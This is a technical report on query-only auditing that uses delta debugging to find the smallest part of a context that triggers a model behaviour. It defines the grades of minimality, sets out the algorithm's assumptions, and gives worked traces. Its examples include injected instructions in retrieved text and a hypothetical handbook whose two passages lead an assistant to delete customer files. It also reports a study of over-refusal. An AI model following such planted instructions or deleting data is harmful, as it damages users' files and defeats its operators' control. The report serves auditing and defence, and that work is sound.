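# Finding the smallest part of an input that triggers a model behaviour, using only queries

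## What a minimal trigger is

A minimal trigger is a part of a language model's input that is enough by itself to produce some behaviour, and from which no piece can be removed without losing that behaviour. Auditors look for one when a model has done something notable on a long input and reading the input doesn't make the cause clear. They delete part of the input, send the rest to the model, check whether the behaviour remains, and use the result to choose the next deletion. This doesn't require the model's weights or internal activations, so it works on a commercial model accessed through an API, where every call costs money or takes time.

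Google's AI Overviews, a feature that answers search questions with generated text, once suggested putting glue in pizza sauce in response to a question about cheese not sticking. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the answer to a joke Reddit comment in the context of the underlying Gemini model. An outside auditor would start with only the strange answer, perhaps two hundred retrieved passages, and permission to send inputs and read outputs. A patient reader might still spot the comment about glue, but would be much less likely to spot two unremarkable passages that do harm only in combination.

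### Units, tests and triggers

The auditor first divides the context into units that the search can remove. A unit can be a word, sentence, passage, document, message, or tool result (text that an outside program returns to an AI agent). U is the set of all units, and n is their number. The rest of the input, usually the user's question and the standing instructions, stays in place throughout the search.

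A query is one call to the audited model. A judge decides whether the output shows the behaviour. The judge can be a simple rule ("the answer recommends glue"), a trained classifier, or another language model.

A test takes a subset S of U, joins its units in their original order, sends them to the model along with the fixed part, and hands the output to the judge. In symbols it is a function

f : 2^U → {yes, no}

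where 2^U is the collection of all subsets of U, and f(S) = yes means that S produces the behaviour. One test may take several queries if the output varies from call to call. The auditor begins with f(U) = yes, having seen the behaviour on the full context, and expects f(∅) = no for the empty context. The second value deserves a real query. If the model recommends glue with no passages at all, the passages hold nothing to find.

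A trigger is any subset S with f(S) = yes. The full context is itself a trigger, so the search is for small ones. *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to models that refuse harmless requests. It uses sentences and then words as units, and a small safety classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, as the judge. For a refused question about how to kill a Python process running in the background, it reports the single word "kill" as the trigger.

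A trigger is always relative to the part of the input that is kept fixed. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to match clients with financial advisors and tested whether one fact about a client was enough to reproduce the model's choice. They kept the list of 13 advisors in every shortened input, because the model would have nothing to choose from without it. Their tests therefore showed only whether a fact was enough when combined with that list.

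The idea comes from software testing. In *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?*, Zeller (1999) describes a new release of the debugger GDB, with 178,000 changed lines, that no longer worked with his graphical front end. His prototype tested subsets of the changes and traced the failure to a single change within a few hours. He named the technique delta debugging, after the differences, or deltas, between the working and the failing version. In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) applied it to a program's input and introduced the algorithm ddmin, which deletes blocks of input and keeps the deletions that preserve the failure. Their best-known case is a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser when printed, which they cut from 896 lines to one in 57 tests. They also cut a recording of 95 user actions to the three needed to cause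 the failure. An auditor can apply the same method to a language model by replacing the browser with the model and the crash detector with a judge.

### Three grades of minimality

"Minimal" can mean three different things here, and the differences matter in practice.

- A trigger T is 1-minimal if f(T∖{u}) = no for every unit u in T. Taking out any single unit stops the behaviour.
- A trigger T is subset-minimal if f(S) = no for every proper subset S of T. No smaller trigger hides inside it.
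- A trigger T is a minimum trigger if f(S) = no for every subset S of U with fewer units than T. No smaller trigger exists anywhere in the context.

A minimum trigger is always subset-minimal, and a subset-minimal trigger is always 1-minimal, but the stronger properties take far more tests to check. For a trigger of 20 units in a context of 200, confirming 1-minimality takes 20 tests. Confirming subset-minimality takes 2^20 − 2 tests, a little over a million, if nothing is known about f. To confirm that it is a minimum trigger, the auditor would have to rule out every set of 19 units or fewer, which is more than 10^26 sets. Zeller and Hildebrandt settled for 1-minimality for this reason, and most later work has followed them.

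When a behaviour is monotone, meaning that adding units to a subset that already produces it never makes it disappear, 1-minimal and subset-minimal are the same property. Suppose T is 1-minimal and some proper subset S of T is also a trigger. Some unit u is in T but not in S. Then S lies inside T∖{u}, so by monotonicity T∖{u} is a trigger too, which contradicts the 1-minimality of T. The 20 tests can therefore replace the million. *The Sets of Power* (2024), a paper on the general theory of such searches, uses the same simplification. A subset-minimal trigger may still not be the minimum trigger. If {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} are both subset-minimal triggers in one context, a search can correctly end on the first and never find the second.

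Without monotonicity, the first two grades can differ, even with only three units. *Computing Minimal Sets on Propositional Formulae I* (2014) gives as its standard non-monotone rule "yes when the number of members is odd". On three units, the whole set gives yes and every pair gives no, so the whole set is 1-minimal, even though any single unit also gives yes.

Paired markup is a less contrived example of much the same pattern as parity. Suppose a context consists of an opening tag, an injected instruction and a closing tag, and the application rejects any input with an unmatched tag before the model can act on it. All three units together produce the behaviour. Removing just one tag causes the application to reject the input, and removing the instruction leaves the model nothing to follow. The set of three is therefore 1-minimal, even though the instruction alone is a trigger. Only a search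 that removes both tags in one step will find that smaller trigger.

Kumbhakern and Gopinath (2026), in *AutoDiDact*, show how large the gap can be. They used delta debugging to reduce, byte by byte, a 95.4 KiB C program that crashes the GCC compiler. After 232,803 tests, the search stopped at 45,061 bytes, not counting whitespace, because removing any single byte would have stopped the crash. Their own tool uses the test results to work out which symbols come in pairs, then deletes those together. It reached 151 bytes in 3,023 tests, so the 1-minimal result was nearly 300 times larger. Program code is an extreme case, since a compiler rejects almost any program that has been cut carelessly. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary prose, though contexts full of JSON, tags or code are more like programs.

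Authors use "minimal" for different grades, so it helps to check which one an author means. The "minimal" fragments of Zhou and colleagues are 1-minimal. Zeller and Hildebrandt use "minimal" without a number for subset-minimal sets. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) looks for the steps of a model's written reasoning that suffice for its answer. Its "minimal core" is the smallest sufficient subset of those steps, which is a minimum trigger in this report's terms.

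### Enough to cause it, or needed for it

A trigger is a set of units that is enough to produce the behaviour. An auditor who wants to stop the behaviour needs to know instead which units to remove. Call R a removal set if f(U∖R) = no, meaning that taking R out of the full context stops the behaviour. If two retrieved pages had both carried the glue joke, either page would be a trigger on its own, but removing only one would not stop the behaviour, so the removal set would have to contain both.

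For monotone behaviours, a set R is a removal set exactly when it shares at least one unit with every trigger. If R misses a trigger, that trigger remains in U∖R and the behaviour persists; otherwise, no complete trigger remains. The subset-minimal removal sets are therefore the minimal "hitting sets" of the subset-minimal triggers, and vice versa. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for explanations of a classifier's predictions. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives a small example in which the only minimal sufficient set is {2, 3} and the minimal removal sets are {2} and {3}.

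One trigger therefore gives only partial guidance for a repair. Removing one of its units disables that trigger but can leave others intact, so a guaranteed fix must remove at least one unit from every trigger. Zhou and colleagues describe their result as a minimal sufficient trigger of the refusal and warn against reading it as the unique root cause.

Pawar and colleagues measured how far the answers to the two questions diverge in eight models or model settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. For each fact about a client, they recorded how often changing it altered the recommended advisor, and how often keeping it while masking the other 17 facts left the recommendation the same. They then used each score to rank the three facts the model had cited. The two rankings correlated only weakly, between 0.18 and 0.35 depending on the model. In a second task, where the models rated prompts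 for risk, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.87. With three facts per ranking and three trials per score, some of the disagreement must be noise. Even so, it would be rash to assume that a decision depends on a fact because that fact is enough to produce it.

### Three assumptions from software debugging

Delta debugging makes three assumptions about the test, which Zeller stated in 1999 and used to prove that his basic algorithm returns a minimal set. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (Tao and Xue, 2025) restates them in set notation. Language models violate all three assumptions in ordinary ways.

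**Monotonicity.** Adding units to a trigger always gives another trigger:

if S ⊆ T and f(S) = yes, then f(T) = yes.

Under this assumption, if f(T) = no, every subset of T is also a no, so the auditor can skip them all. A single no on four units settles 16 subsets, including the full set and the empty set. The assumption fails when an added passage counteracts the first. For example, a model that repeated the advice in the glue comment may stop doing so if a comment next to it reads "that was a joke, do not eat glue".

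**Unambiguity.** Any two triggers have a trigger in common:

if f(S) = yes and f(T) = yes, then f(S ∩ T) = yes.

In words, the behaviour has only one independent cause in the context. Retrieved text often violates this condition because sources repeat each other. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One passage in the context honestly states the date, and another is an injected instruction to output that same date. Each is a trigger, but their intersection is empty, and the empty context does not produce the behaviour. A search that returns a single trigger may return the honest passage and miss the injection. Zeller dealt with ambiguity by undoing the changes already found and running the search again.

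**Consistency.** Every test has a definite outcome:

f(S) ∈ {yes, no} for every S ⊆ U.

In software, the usual exception is a half-changed program that does not compile, so the test cannot show whether the original failure is still there. Zeller gave such cases a third verdict, "unresolved". Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) needed the same verdict for language models in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, where they used delta debugging to shorten the worked example in a prompt for translating programming requests into logical formulas. A shortened prompt counted as unresolved if the model returned well-formed formulas that differed from the originals, or if it gave the right formulas once but not on a second run, which can happen through random variation alone. The formal definition in Zeller and Hildebrandt treats an unresolved test as "not a failure", which for an auditor means "not a yes".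 A 1-minimal result can therefore contain units whose removal only gave an unresolved result.

### AND, OR and an example with eight passages

Two simple structures account for much of what auditors meet. In an AND structure the behaviour needs every member of some set M:

f(S) = yes exactly when M ⊆ S.

Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Alice or Charlie is taller. One passage states that Alice is taller than Bob, another that Bob is taller than Charlie, and the answer needs both. In an OR structure any one member of M is enough:

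f(S) = yes exactly when S ∩ M ≠ ∅.

The two *Andor* passages are of this kind. One obvious shortcut fails for each structure. With an AND of two or more units, testing each unit alone never triggers the behaviour. With an OR, removing one unit at a time from the full context never stops the behaviour, because another member of M is still there. The minimal removal set is therefore any single member of M for an AND and all of M for an OR.

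Both structures are monotone, but an OR with two or more members is ambiguous. The three assumptions together allow only an AND. If we intersect all the triggers in a context one after another, each intersection is again a trigger by unambiguity, so the units common to all triggers form a trigger M. Every trigger contains M, and by monotonicity every set that contains M is a trigger, which is the definition of an AND over M. M is then the only 1-minimal trigger, the only subset-minimal trigger and the minimum trigger. The original theory of delta debugging is simplest in this case.

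A small AND, where a behaviour needs several parts of the input together, is a convenient test case for comparing search methods. Suppose a context has eight passages, numbered 1 to 8, and the behaviour appears exactly when passages 1 and 8 are both present. An example in Tao and Xue has the same pattern. It is an eight-line C program that should print "Line 7" at the end but prints "Line 10". Line 8 contains the mistake, and the program does not compile without line 1, so the failure needs both lines.

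Suppose a language model assistant with access to a customer's files reads eight passages from a company handbook. Passage 1 explains that "spring cleaning" means deleting old customer files. Passage 8 asks the reader to do the spring cleaning before answering any question. The assistant deletes files when it has both passages, but not when either is missing.

Of the 256 subsets of the eight passages, 64 contain both 1 and 8 and are therefore triggers. Only {1, 8} is 1-minimal, and the minimal removal sets are {1} and {8}. The example is awkward because the two passages are in different halves of the context. An auditor who tests passages 1 to 4, then 5 to 8, gets "no" both times, although the full context gives "yes".

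## Choosing the units, the way to remove them and the test for the behaviour

The handbook in the last example was already divided into eight passages. In a real audit, the auditor has to decide where to divide the context, what to leave in place of the removed text, and which outputs count as the behaviour. A poor choice on any of these can spoil the result, however good the search method is.

### Where to cut

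Smaller units give a more precise answer, but there are more of them to test. Suppose a context holds 200 passages of 10 sentences, with 15 words to a sentence, and one word is responsible for the behaviour. Removing each word in turn takes 30,000 tests. An auditor who uses coarse-to-fine search needs 200 tests to find the right passage, 10 more to find the sentence and 15 more to find the word, or 225 in all. This saves the most tests for methods that test units one at a time. A search that halves the context at each step needs about 15 tests to find the same word, whichever units it starts with.

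Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar (2024), in *CELL your Model*, measured the trade-off between the number of model calls and the size of the edit on short prompts. Their program replaces pieces of a prompt, each a set number of consecutive words, until the response changes in a chosen way. For Llama-2-13b, one-word pieces took 25.3 model calls on average, two-word pieces 13.2 and three-word pieces 9.2. Going from one word to two roughly halved the calls but raised the average edit distance between the old and new prompts by about a third, from 0.12 to 0.16.

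| Unit | Where it works well | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Word | Short prompts, refusals that depend on wording | Most cuts leave broken sentences |
| Sentence | Injected instructions, single facts | "It" and "however" lose what they refer to |
| Passage | Retrieved text, which the application has already divided | Harmless text comes along with the trigger |
| Document, message or tool result | First pass over a long context | A few guilty words sit among thousands |
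| Parse-tree node | JSON, HTML, program code | The auditor needs a parser |

*Delta Debugging*, a chapter of an online text on program reduction, lists similar trade-offs for code. Removing single characters often produces invalid programs, and removing a line breaks any statement that runs over several lines. Removing tree nodes follows the syntax but requires parsing the program.

A badly placed boundary can split a trigger. Suppose the software cuts the handbook every 100 words, and one cut falls inside the instruction in passage 8, so that one piece ends with "do the spring" and the next begins with "cleaning before answering any question". Neither piece works without the other, so a behaviour that needed two units now needs three, and the auditor ends up with 300 words of which perhaps 30 matter. A unit can also contain both the trigger and text that suppresses its effect. If the glue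 comment and the reply calling it a joke are in the same passage, that passage may not trigger the behaviour on its own. Cutting at the ends of sentences and paragraphs avoids most splits and requires no extra queries. PromptLocate, a tool for finding injected instructions, also groups text into segments by meaning.

Structured text is best treated as a tree. Hierarchical delta debugging, which Misherghi and Su introduced in 2006, parses the input and works down the parse tree from the root. At each level it deletes whole nodes, then looks inside only those that remain. A chat log also forms a tree, with messages at the top, then paragraphs, then sentences.

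In a small example from Kumbhakern and Gopinath, supplying better boundaries reduced both the number of queries and the size of the result. A compiler crashes on any call to a function named "trace", and the input is 49 bytes of C code. Delta debugging by byte used 111 queries, 103 of them on code that failed to compile, and stopped at 36 bytes. Many of its cuts split a name. When they supplied the boundaries of C's words and symbols, the search took 58 queries and reached 34 bytes. When they also supplied the matching brackets, so that the search could delete a whole bracketed group or just its two brackets, it took 47 queries and reached 25 bytes.

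Their tool AutoDiDact finds such boundaries using only the yes-or-no test. It inserts a possible separator, such as a space, at many positions and counts a position as a boundary if the crash still occurs. It accepts the space as a separator because inserting a rare character in the same places stops the crash. To find brackets, it adds or removes two symbols together and then each one alone. If the crash still occurs only when both are changed together, it treats the symbols as a pair. On inputs of at least 10 KiB, the outputs were 98% smaller than those of byte-level delta debugging, with 87% fewer queries. On inputs under 1 KiB, the outputs were 30% smaller but took 1.79 times as many queries.

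The method probably transfers poorly to language models. Finding the separator alone took about 280 queries on text inputs, which could be all the queries an auditor has. A language model also usually tolerates a stray character that a compiler would reject, so the test would return yes almost everywhere and reveal no boundaries. In that case AutoDiDact falls back to bytes. Inferring structure makes more sense when the application has a strict parser in front of the model. Otherwise an ordinary sentence splitter or JSON parser can divide the input without any queries.

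### What to leave in the gap

Taking a unit out changes more than the information in the context. The four usual methods differ in what else they disturb.

| Method | Length and position | Grammar | Added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Text shrinks and later units move up | Breaks if the unit is smaller than a sentence | None |
| Neutral placeholder | Nearly unchanged if the placeholder is about as long | Breaks, but in the same way each time | An odd string, repeated at every gap |
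| Paraphrase | Nearly unchanged | Intact | The same meaning in new words |
| Contrastive replacement | Nearly unchanged | Intact | A different meaning |

Deletion is the natural choice for passages and documents because their number already varies between inputs. An application may retrieve 200 passages for one question and five for the next. With words, the choice between deletion and a placeholder is harder. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) compared five removal methods on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models trained as text classifiers. They removed the same randomly chosen words by each method and measured the models' accuracy afterwards. Accuracy stayed highest when they replaced the words with the model's own mask token or edited its attention mechanism to hide them. With RoBERTa,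 accuracy was up to 4.7 points lower with plain deletion than with the attention edit. Averaging the predictions over many plausible replacements for the words was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

An auditor can't edit attention through an API, and the result for the mask token doesn't apply directly to chat models, because BERT's pretraining used that token throughout. For a chat model, a placeholder such as "REDACTED" is ordinary text with its own meaning, and the model may comment on it or become more cautious.

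Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the information, so it tests something different from the other methods. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process but explains how to stop one, the wording caused the refusal. If an injected instruction still works after being paraphrased, its exact wording wasn't needed. Neither result shows whether the model would behave the same way without the sentence, so a search for a trigger also needs a method that removes the information.

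Contrastive replacement swaps a unit for something plausible but different. Luss and colleagues mask a piece of the prompt, have a second language model fill the gap, and send the result to the model they are studying. In the simpler of their two algorithms, they keep whichever replacement changes the response most and repeat until the change is large enough. In one example, they asked the model what tips poor people could give to rich people so that they don't go broke. Replacing "rich" with "other" and "give to" with "share with" changed the advice from diversifying investments to making a budget and building an emergency fund.

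The new prompts read naturally, but the filler adds content of its own. Another prompt asked whom the model would "kill and save" from any time in history, and the model answered that it would kill Hitler. With "kill" replaced by "go back", it said it would go back in time and save its great-grandmother. The word "kill" mattered, but part of the new answer came from the words "go back". A replacement that stops a behaviour may therefore have suppressed it instead of removing its cause. Such a replacement also identifies units that the behaviour needed in the full prompt, which are closer to a removal set than to a trigger.

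### The objection that reduced inputs are unnatural

Near the end of a search, the inputs are fragments that no user would send. The model's response to a fragment may be weak evidence of how it handled the original input. If so, the search result is an artefact of removing units.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) give the best-known example in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They repeatedly removed the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. In one input, a paragraph about Nikola Tesla with the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", they left the paragraph unchanged and reduced the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. With the paragraph held fixed, "did" triggers that answer but explains almost nothing about why the model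 gives it.

The example was typical, as reduced questions on this dataset averaged 2.3 words. People who answered the reduced questions scored 32 out of 100, against 81 for people who saw the originals. When crowd workers compared the reduced inputs with inputs cut at random to the same length, their preferences were close to even on most of the tasks. Feng and colleagues blamed the models' overconfidence, since training had not taught them to be unsure about nonsense. After they fine-tuned the question-answering model to be uncertain on reduced inputs, the average reduced question grew to 5.0 words, which is still short for a question, with no loss of accuracy on normal ones.

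In the same year, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, made such fragments the goal. They defined a sufficient input subset as a minimal set S of input features that keeps the model's score at or above a threshold when everything else is masked:

f(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f is the model's numerical score, x_S is the input with everything outside S masked, and τ is the threshold. To find S, they repeatedly mask the feature whose removal lowers the score least, until every feature is masked. They then restore features in reverse order until the score reaches τ. They mask every feature because the score can fall below τ and then recover as more are masked, which is a failure of monotonicity. Next they mask S and search again for other, separate triggers. In one beer review they found three, each enough for a positive prediction about the aroma. If the fully masked input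 already reaches τ, they report no subset, which is the same precaution as testing the empty context.

With 200 units, an auditor needs 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 evaluations for a single descent. The descent also requires a numerical score, but many APIs return only text.

Hase and colleagues think the objection is often stated badly. For a given trained model, the output clearly changed because the experimenter changed the input. But people read the result as a fact about what the model learned, and on inputs unlike its training data, a model's output depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier trained only on single words and then tested by masking. Every explanation would compare a word with the mask token, about which the classifier had learned nothing.

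Their remedy was to add heavily reduced inputs to the training data. This improved accuracy on reduced inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it by 0.7 points on normal ones. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, random search found small subsets that preserved all of the ordinary models' confidence, but the best subsets it found for the retrained models lowered confidence by about 15 points. Some of the easy triggers therefore seem to have arisen because the ordinary models weren't trained on cut-up text. The other datasets showed no large change of this kind.

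Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, replaced words in medical exam questions with the string "UNKWORDS" and gave the questions to a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured missingness bias, the shift in how often a model chooses each answer when parts of its inputs are masked, and found that it depended on the share of the input removed. A trigger search starts with almost all of the input present and ends with almost all of it gone, so its last tests may be biased differently from its first. Their correction fits a linear adjustment to the model's output scores, which an auditor who sees only text can't apply. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and larger current models may be less affected by masking.

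The first of two good replies to the objection is that a fragment can look meaningless to people and still carry real information. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) kept only 5% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The classifiers did as well on these as on whole images. New classifiers trained only on the remaining pixels did nearly as well on test images cut in the same way, so the pixels held real patterns in the data. But the patterns were specific to one model. One network classified its own pixel subsets with 94.8% accuracy, while a second network that differed only in its training run classified them with 25.8% accuracy. Hase and colleagues would expect random starting weights to cause this difference. It matters less to an auditor, who wants to know about one particular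 model, than to someone studying models in general.

The other reply is that strange triggers also turn up when every reduced input is valid. In *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020) applied delta debugging to neural networks that detect security flaws in program code. They tested only reductions that compiled, then used a separate analysis tool to check whether the shortest version still contained the original flaw. The networks' recall, the share of flawed programs they caught, fell from the high 90s to around 60% when a catch counted only if the flaw had survived. In many cases, then, the networks had been responding to something other than the flaw, which an auditor would have missed by dismissing every odd trigger as an artefact.

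The objection is strongest for single words and weak for whole passages. For single words, the auditor can run two checks that take few queries. The first is to repeat the final tests with a different removal method, since a trigger that works with both deletion and placeholders is less likely to depend on the form of the gap. The second is to test random subsets of the same size. If "Astor's" and "money" each produce the Tesla answer as readily as "did", the answer comes from the paragraph and doesn't depend on which of these words is kept.

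### Deciding what counts as the behaviour

A search removes anything that the judge doesn't require. Suppose an auditor studying a refusal uses the rule "the output contains 'I can't'" as the judge. The search tries the fragment "process running in the", and the model replies that it can't tell what the user is asking. That reply also contains "I can't", so from then on the search is reducing a request for clarification instead of a refusal.

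Software engineers call this slippage. Holmes, Groce and Alipour, in *Mitigating (and Exploiting) Test Reduction Slippage*, say it occurs when a reduced test detects a different set of faults from the original. They planted pairs of faults in a small Python program and found slippage in slightly over 8% of 7,500 reductions. With Mozilla's JavaScript engine, it happened in 3 of 113 cases. Earlier work on the same engine had estimated 23%, and they attribute the higher rate to a much more aggressive reducer. The rate also depends on the test for the behaviour. *Reducers are Fuzzers*, a blog post on program reduction, reports that reducing an input for one bug often leads to a different bug when the failure is a segmentation fault, a memory error with many possible causes.

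The main defence is a narrow definition. MacIver (2019), in *Notes on Test-Case Reduction*, describes the rule used in his testing tool Hypothesis, which accepts a reduced input only if it raises the same type of exception from the same line of code. *Reducing Compiler and Interpreter Bugs*, a chapter of the same online text as *Delta Debugging*, recommends a separate test for each type of failure. A language model auditor can do likewise:

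- For a wrong answer, require the same wrong answer. A context stripped of its facts will produce plenty of other mistakes.
- For a refusal, require that the model declines the original request for the original kind of reason.
- For an action by an agent, require the same tool and the same target. "Deletes customer files" is safer than "deletes something".

The definition of the behaviour must be broad enough to include the original output. The Frama-C project (2013), which develops a tool for analysing C programs, wanted its reduced test cases to be strictly standard C. But it started from a Linux kernel file that didn't meet that requirement, so the search would have had no valid starting point. An auditor should therefore run the finished judge on the full context before anything else.

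Exact match needs the least computation and rarely gives a false positive. It suits multiple-choice answers, short facts and tool calls, but it misses the same behaviour expressed in different words. A trained classifier tolerates rewording and needs little computation, but its categories may not fit the behaviour being tested. For example, the safety classifier that Zhou and colleagues used detects refusals in general, and its measured accuracy should be reported with their results. A language model can apply a written definition as narrow as the auditor likes, but this requires another model call for each output. It can also be lenient or inconsistent, and if the output repeats an injected instruction, that instruction becomes part of the language model's input too.

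Testing for output similarity requires only the original response and a threshold, not a definition of the behaviour. Luss and colleagues used a model that scores which of two responses people would prefer, another that detects contradictions, and, for summaries, a score based on shared words. Each can mislead a trigger search. "Add glue to the sauce" and "do not add glue to the sauce" share most of their words, so a shared-word score could rate them as similar. A contradiction detector would separate those two, but it might pass an unrelated answer as unchanged because that answer doesn't contradict the original.

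Whatever its form, a judge that gives yes too easily produces triggers that are too small. Suppose the true trigger has four units, the behaviour is monotone, and the search has removed everything else. It now tries removing each of the four. The correct result is no every time. If the judge wrongly gives yes in 5% of such cases, independently, the chance that the search throws away a needed unit is

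1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19

By that point the search has usually tried many other deletions that broke the trigger. If it has tried 40 and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false yes is 1 − 0.95^40 ≈ 0.87. At a rate of 1% the chance is still 0.33, and keeping it under 0.05 requires a rate of about 0.13%. If the false yes comes early, the result will lack a needed unit and may also contain many harmless ones, because later tests no longer show which deletions matter.

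A false no is less harmful than a false yes. It leaves an unneeded unit in place, but delta debugging will usually test that unit again, while a unit deleted because of a false yes is never restored. When in doubt, the auditor should make the judge stricter. Repeating the query helps when outputs vary randomly, but it doesn't correct a judge that misreads the same kind of output every time.

It is hard to show that a judge is good enough. Its accuracy on ordinary conversations is a poor guide, because fragments of an input provoke unusual replies. A better check is to send the model random subsets of the input and compare the judge's verdicts with a human reading of the outputs. Even if the judge wrongly flags none of 50 outputs that lack the behaviour, this shows only that its false-positive rate is probably below 6%.

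Planning for mistakes is more practical. MacIver's tool records every successful reduction so that it can resume from the point where the search went wrong. An auditor can likewise save each accepted subset with its output, and read the last output before trusting the result. If that output doesn't show the behaviour, an earlier one does. For a monotone behaviour, every accepted subset up to some point is a genuine trigger and none after it is, so the auditor can find that point by binary search. With 12 saved outputs, this takes at most four readings. The search can then restart from the last genuine trigger with a stricter judge.

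## Shrinking a context with delta debugging

Once an auditor has chosen the units, the way to remove them and the judge, the rest of the search can be automated. The usual choice is ddmin, a delta debugging algorithm that Hildebrandt and Zeller first described in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000), a shorter forerunner of their 2002 article. This account assumes that the same subset always gives the same answer. Random outputs require a majority vote over several queries.

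### The steps

The search keeps a current set C, which is always a trigger, and a number k of blocks.

1. Set C to the full context and k to 2.
2. Cut C into k consecutive blocks of roughly equal size.
3. Test each block alone. If one gives yes, make it the new C, set k back to 2 and return to step 2.
4. If no block works, test each complement, which is C with one block taken out. If one gives yes, make it the new C, lower k by one (but not below 2) and return to step 2.
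5. If no complement works either and some block still has more than one unit, double k, up to the number of units in C, and return to step 2.
6. If every block is a single unit, stop and return C.

Keeping only one block shrinks the context a lot but seldom works, so the search also tries removing one block at a time, which works more often. Step 4 lowers k by one so that the remaining blocks stay as they were. If it reset k to two, the search would have to repeat the coarser splits before it could try removing another small block.

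Tao and Xue trace ddmin on their eight-line C program, which fails only when lines 1 and 8 are both present. The same steps apply to the handbook, where passage 1 explains "spring cleaning" and passage 8 contains the request for it.

| Tests | Current set | k | Outcome | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1 to 8 | 2 | Both halves: no | 0 |
| 3–8 | 1 to 8 | 4 | Each pair alone: no. Without {1, 2}: no. Without {3, 4}: yes | 0 |
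| 9–13 | {1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8} | 3 | Each pair alone: no. Without {1, 2}: no. Without {5, 6}: yes | 4 |
| 14–15 | {1, 2, 7, 8} | 2 | Both pairs: no | 2 |
| 16–21 | {1, 2, 7, 8} | 4 | Each passage alone: no. Without 1: no. Without 2: yes | 0 |
| 22–26 | {1, 7, 8} | 3 | Each passage alone: no. Without 1: no. Without 7: yes | 4 |
| 27–28 | {1, 8} | 2 | Each passage alone: no. Stop | 2 |

Rounds with two blocks need only two tests, because each block is the complement of the other. The search makes no progress until it removes a pair from the middle. Only four of the 28 tests return yes.

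Twelve of the 28 tests repeat a subset that the search has already tested. An auditor who stores every answer with the exact text sent can look those up, which leaves 16 tests to run. Hildebrandt and Zeller give a similar example in which the failure needs three of eight units, {1, 7, 8}, and the search takes 19 different tests.

### Why the result is 1-minimal, and why a smaller trigger may exist

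The search can stop only at step 6. By then every block is a single unit, and in step 4 the auditor has tested C without each of its units and got no every time, so C is 1-minimal by definition. (If C has only one unit, removing it leaves the empty context, which the auditor tested at the start.) Hildebrandt and Zeller's proof doesn't assume monotonicity or unambiguity, so the guarantee holds even when both assumptions fail.

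The guarantee is also weak, because ddmin accepts the first cut that preserves the behaviour and never restores what it removed. Suppose passages 1, 2 and 3 together produce a behaviour, and passage 8 produces it alone. The first test keeps passages 1 to 4 and still produces the behaviour, so ddmin discards passage 8 with the rest and ends with three passages when one would have been enough. Testing the second half first would have found passage 8. The Mozilla page similarly contained several menus of the kind that crashed the browser, and ddmin returned one of them.

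Without monotonicity, ddmin can also stop at a result far larger than the minimum trigger. *Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives an eight-line Python program in which any valid call to one faulty function causes the error, and lines 3 and 8 are enough to cause it. Reaching those two lines requires removing lines 4 to 7 together, which ddmin never tries because its blocks end after lines 2, 4 and 6. It stops after 28 tests with seven of the eight lines, having removed only line 3, which the two-line trigger needs. An opening tag and its closing tag in a prompt can cause the same problem if they fall in different blocks.

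### How many tests it takes

ddmin is fastest when one unit causes the behaviour and every subset that includes the unit is a trigger. One of the two halves then always gives yes, so the search spends at most two tests on each halving, or

2 log₂ n

in total, where n is the number of units. For 200 passages that is about 15. Zeller, in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, reports a run close to this case. A file of a million random characters crashed CRTPLOT, a Unix plotting program, and ddmin cut it to a single character in 24 tests.

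The upper bound is

n² + 3n

which comes from an input that is awkward in two ways. First, nothing works until the blocks are single units, and getting there takes 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2n ≈ 4n tests. After that, the only removable unit in each round is the last one the search tries. A round with k blocks left takes 2k tests and removes one unit, so these rounds add 2(n − 1) + 2(n − 2) + … + 2 = n² − n. For 200 passages the bound is 40,600 tests. No behaviour with fixed answers actually gets there, because the search would need a yes on the first half of the context after an earlier no on the same half. A cache would also answer nearly half of the tests, since each round tests the same single units again.

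A larger version of the handbook is a better guide to how many tests an auditor will need. If the behaviour needs exactly the first and last of n passages, and n is a power of two, ddmin with a cache takes 7 log₂ n − 5 tests. That is 16 tests for eight passages and 51 for 256, so when the trigger is small, the number of tests grows much more slowly than the context.

Large, scattered triggers slow the search. Hodován and Kiss (2016), in *Practical Improvements to the Minimizing Delta Debugging Algorithm*, built an artificial case with 100 units in which the failure requires every second unit. Minimizing it took 472 different tests, and another 3,237 results came from the cache.

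### Dropping the tests of single blocks

Hodován and Kiss also reduced six web pages that triggered internal errors in the WebKit and Chromium browser engines. On one page of 3,791 lines, ddmin needed 5,958 test results, and 5,127 of them were already in the cache. Only 831 tests had to be run, so a cache is the first thing to add.

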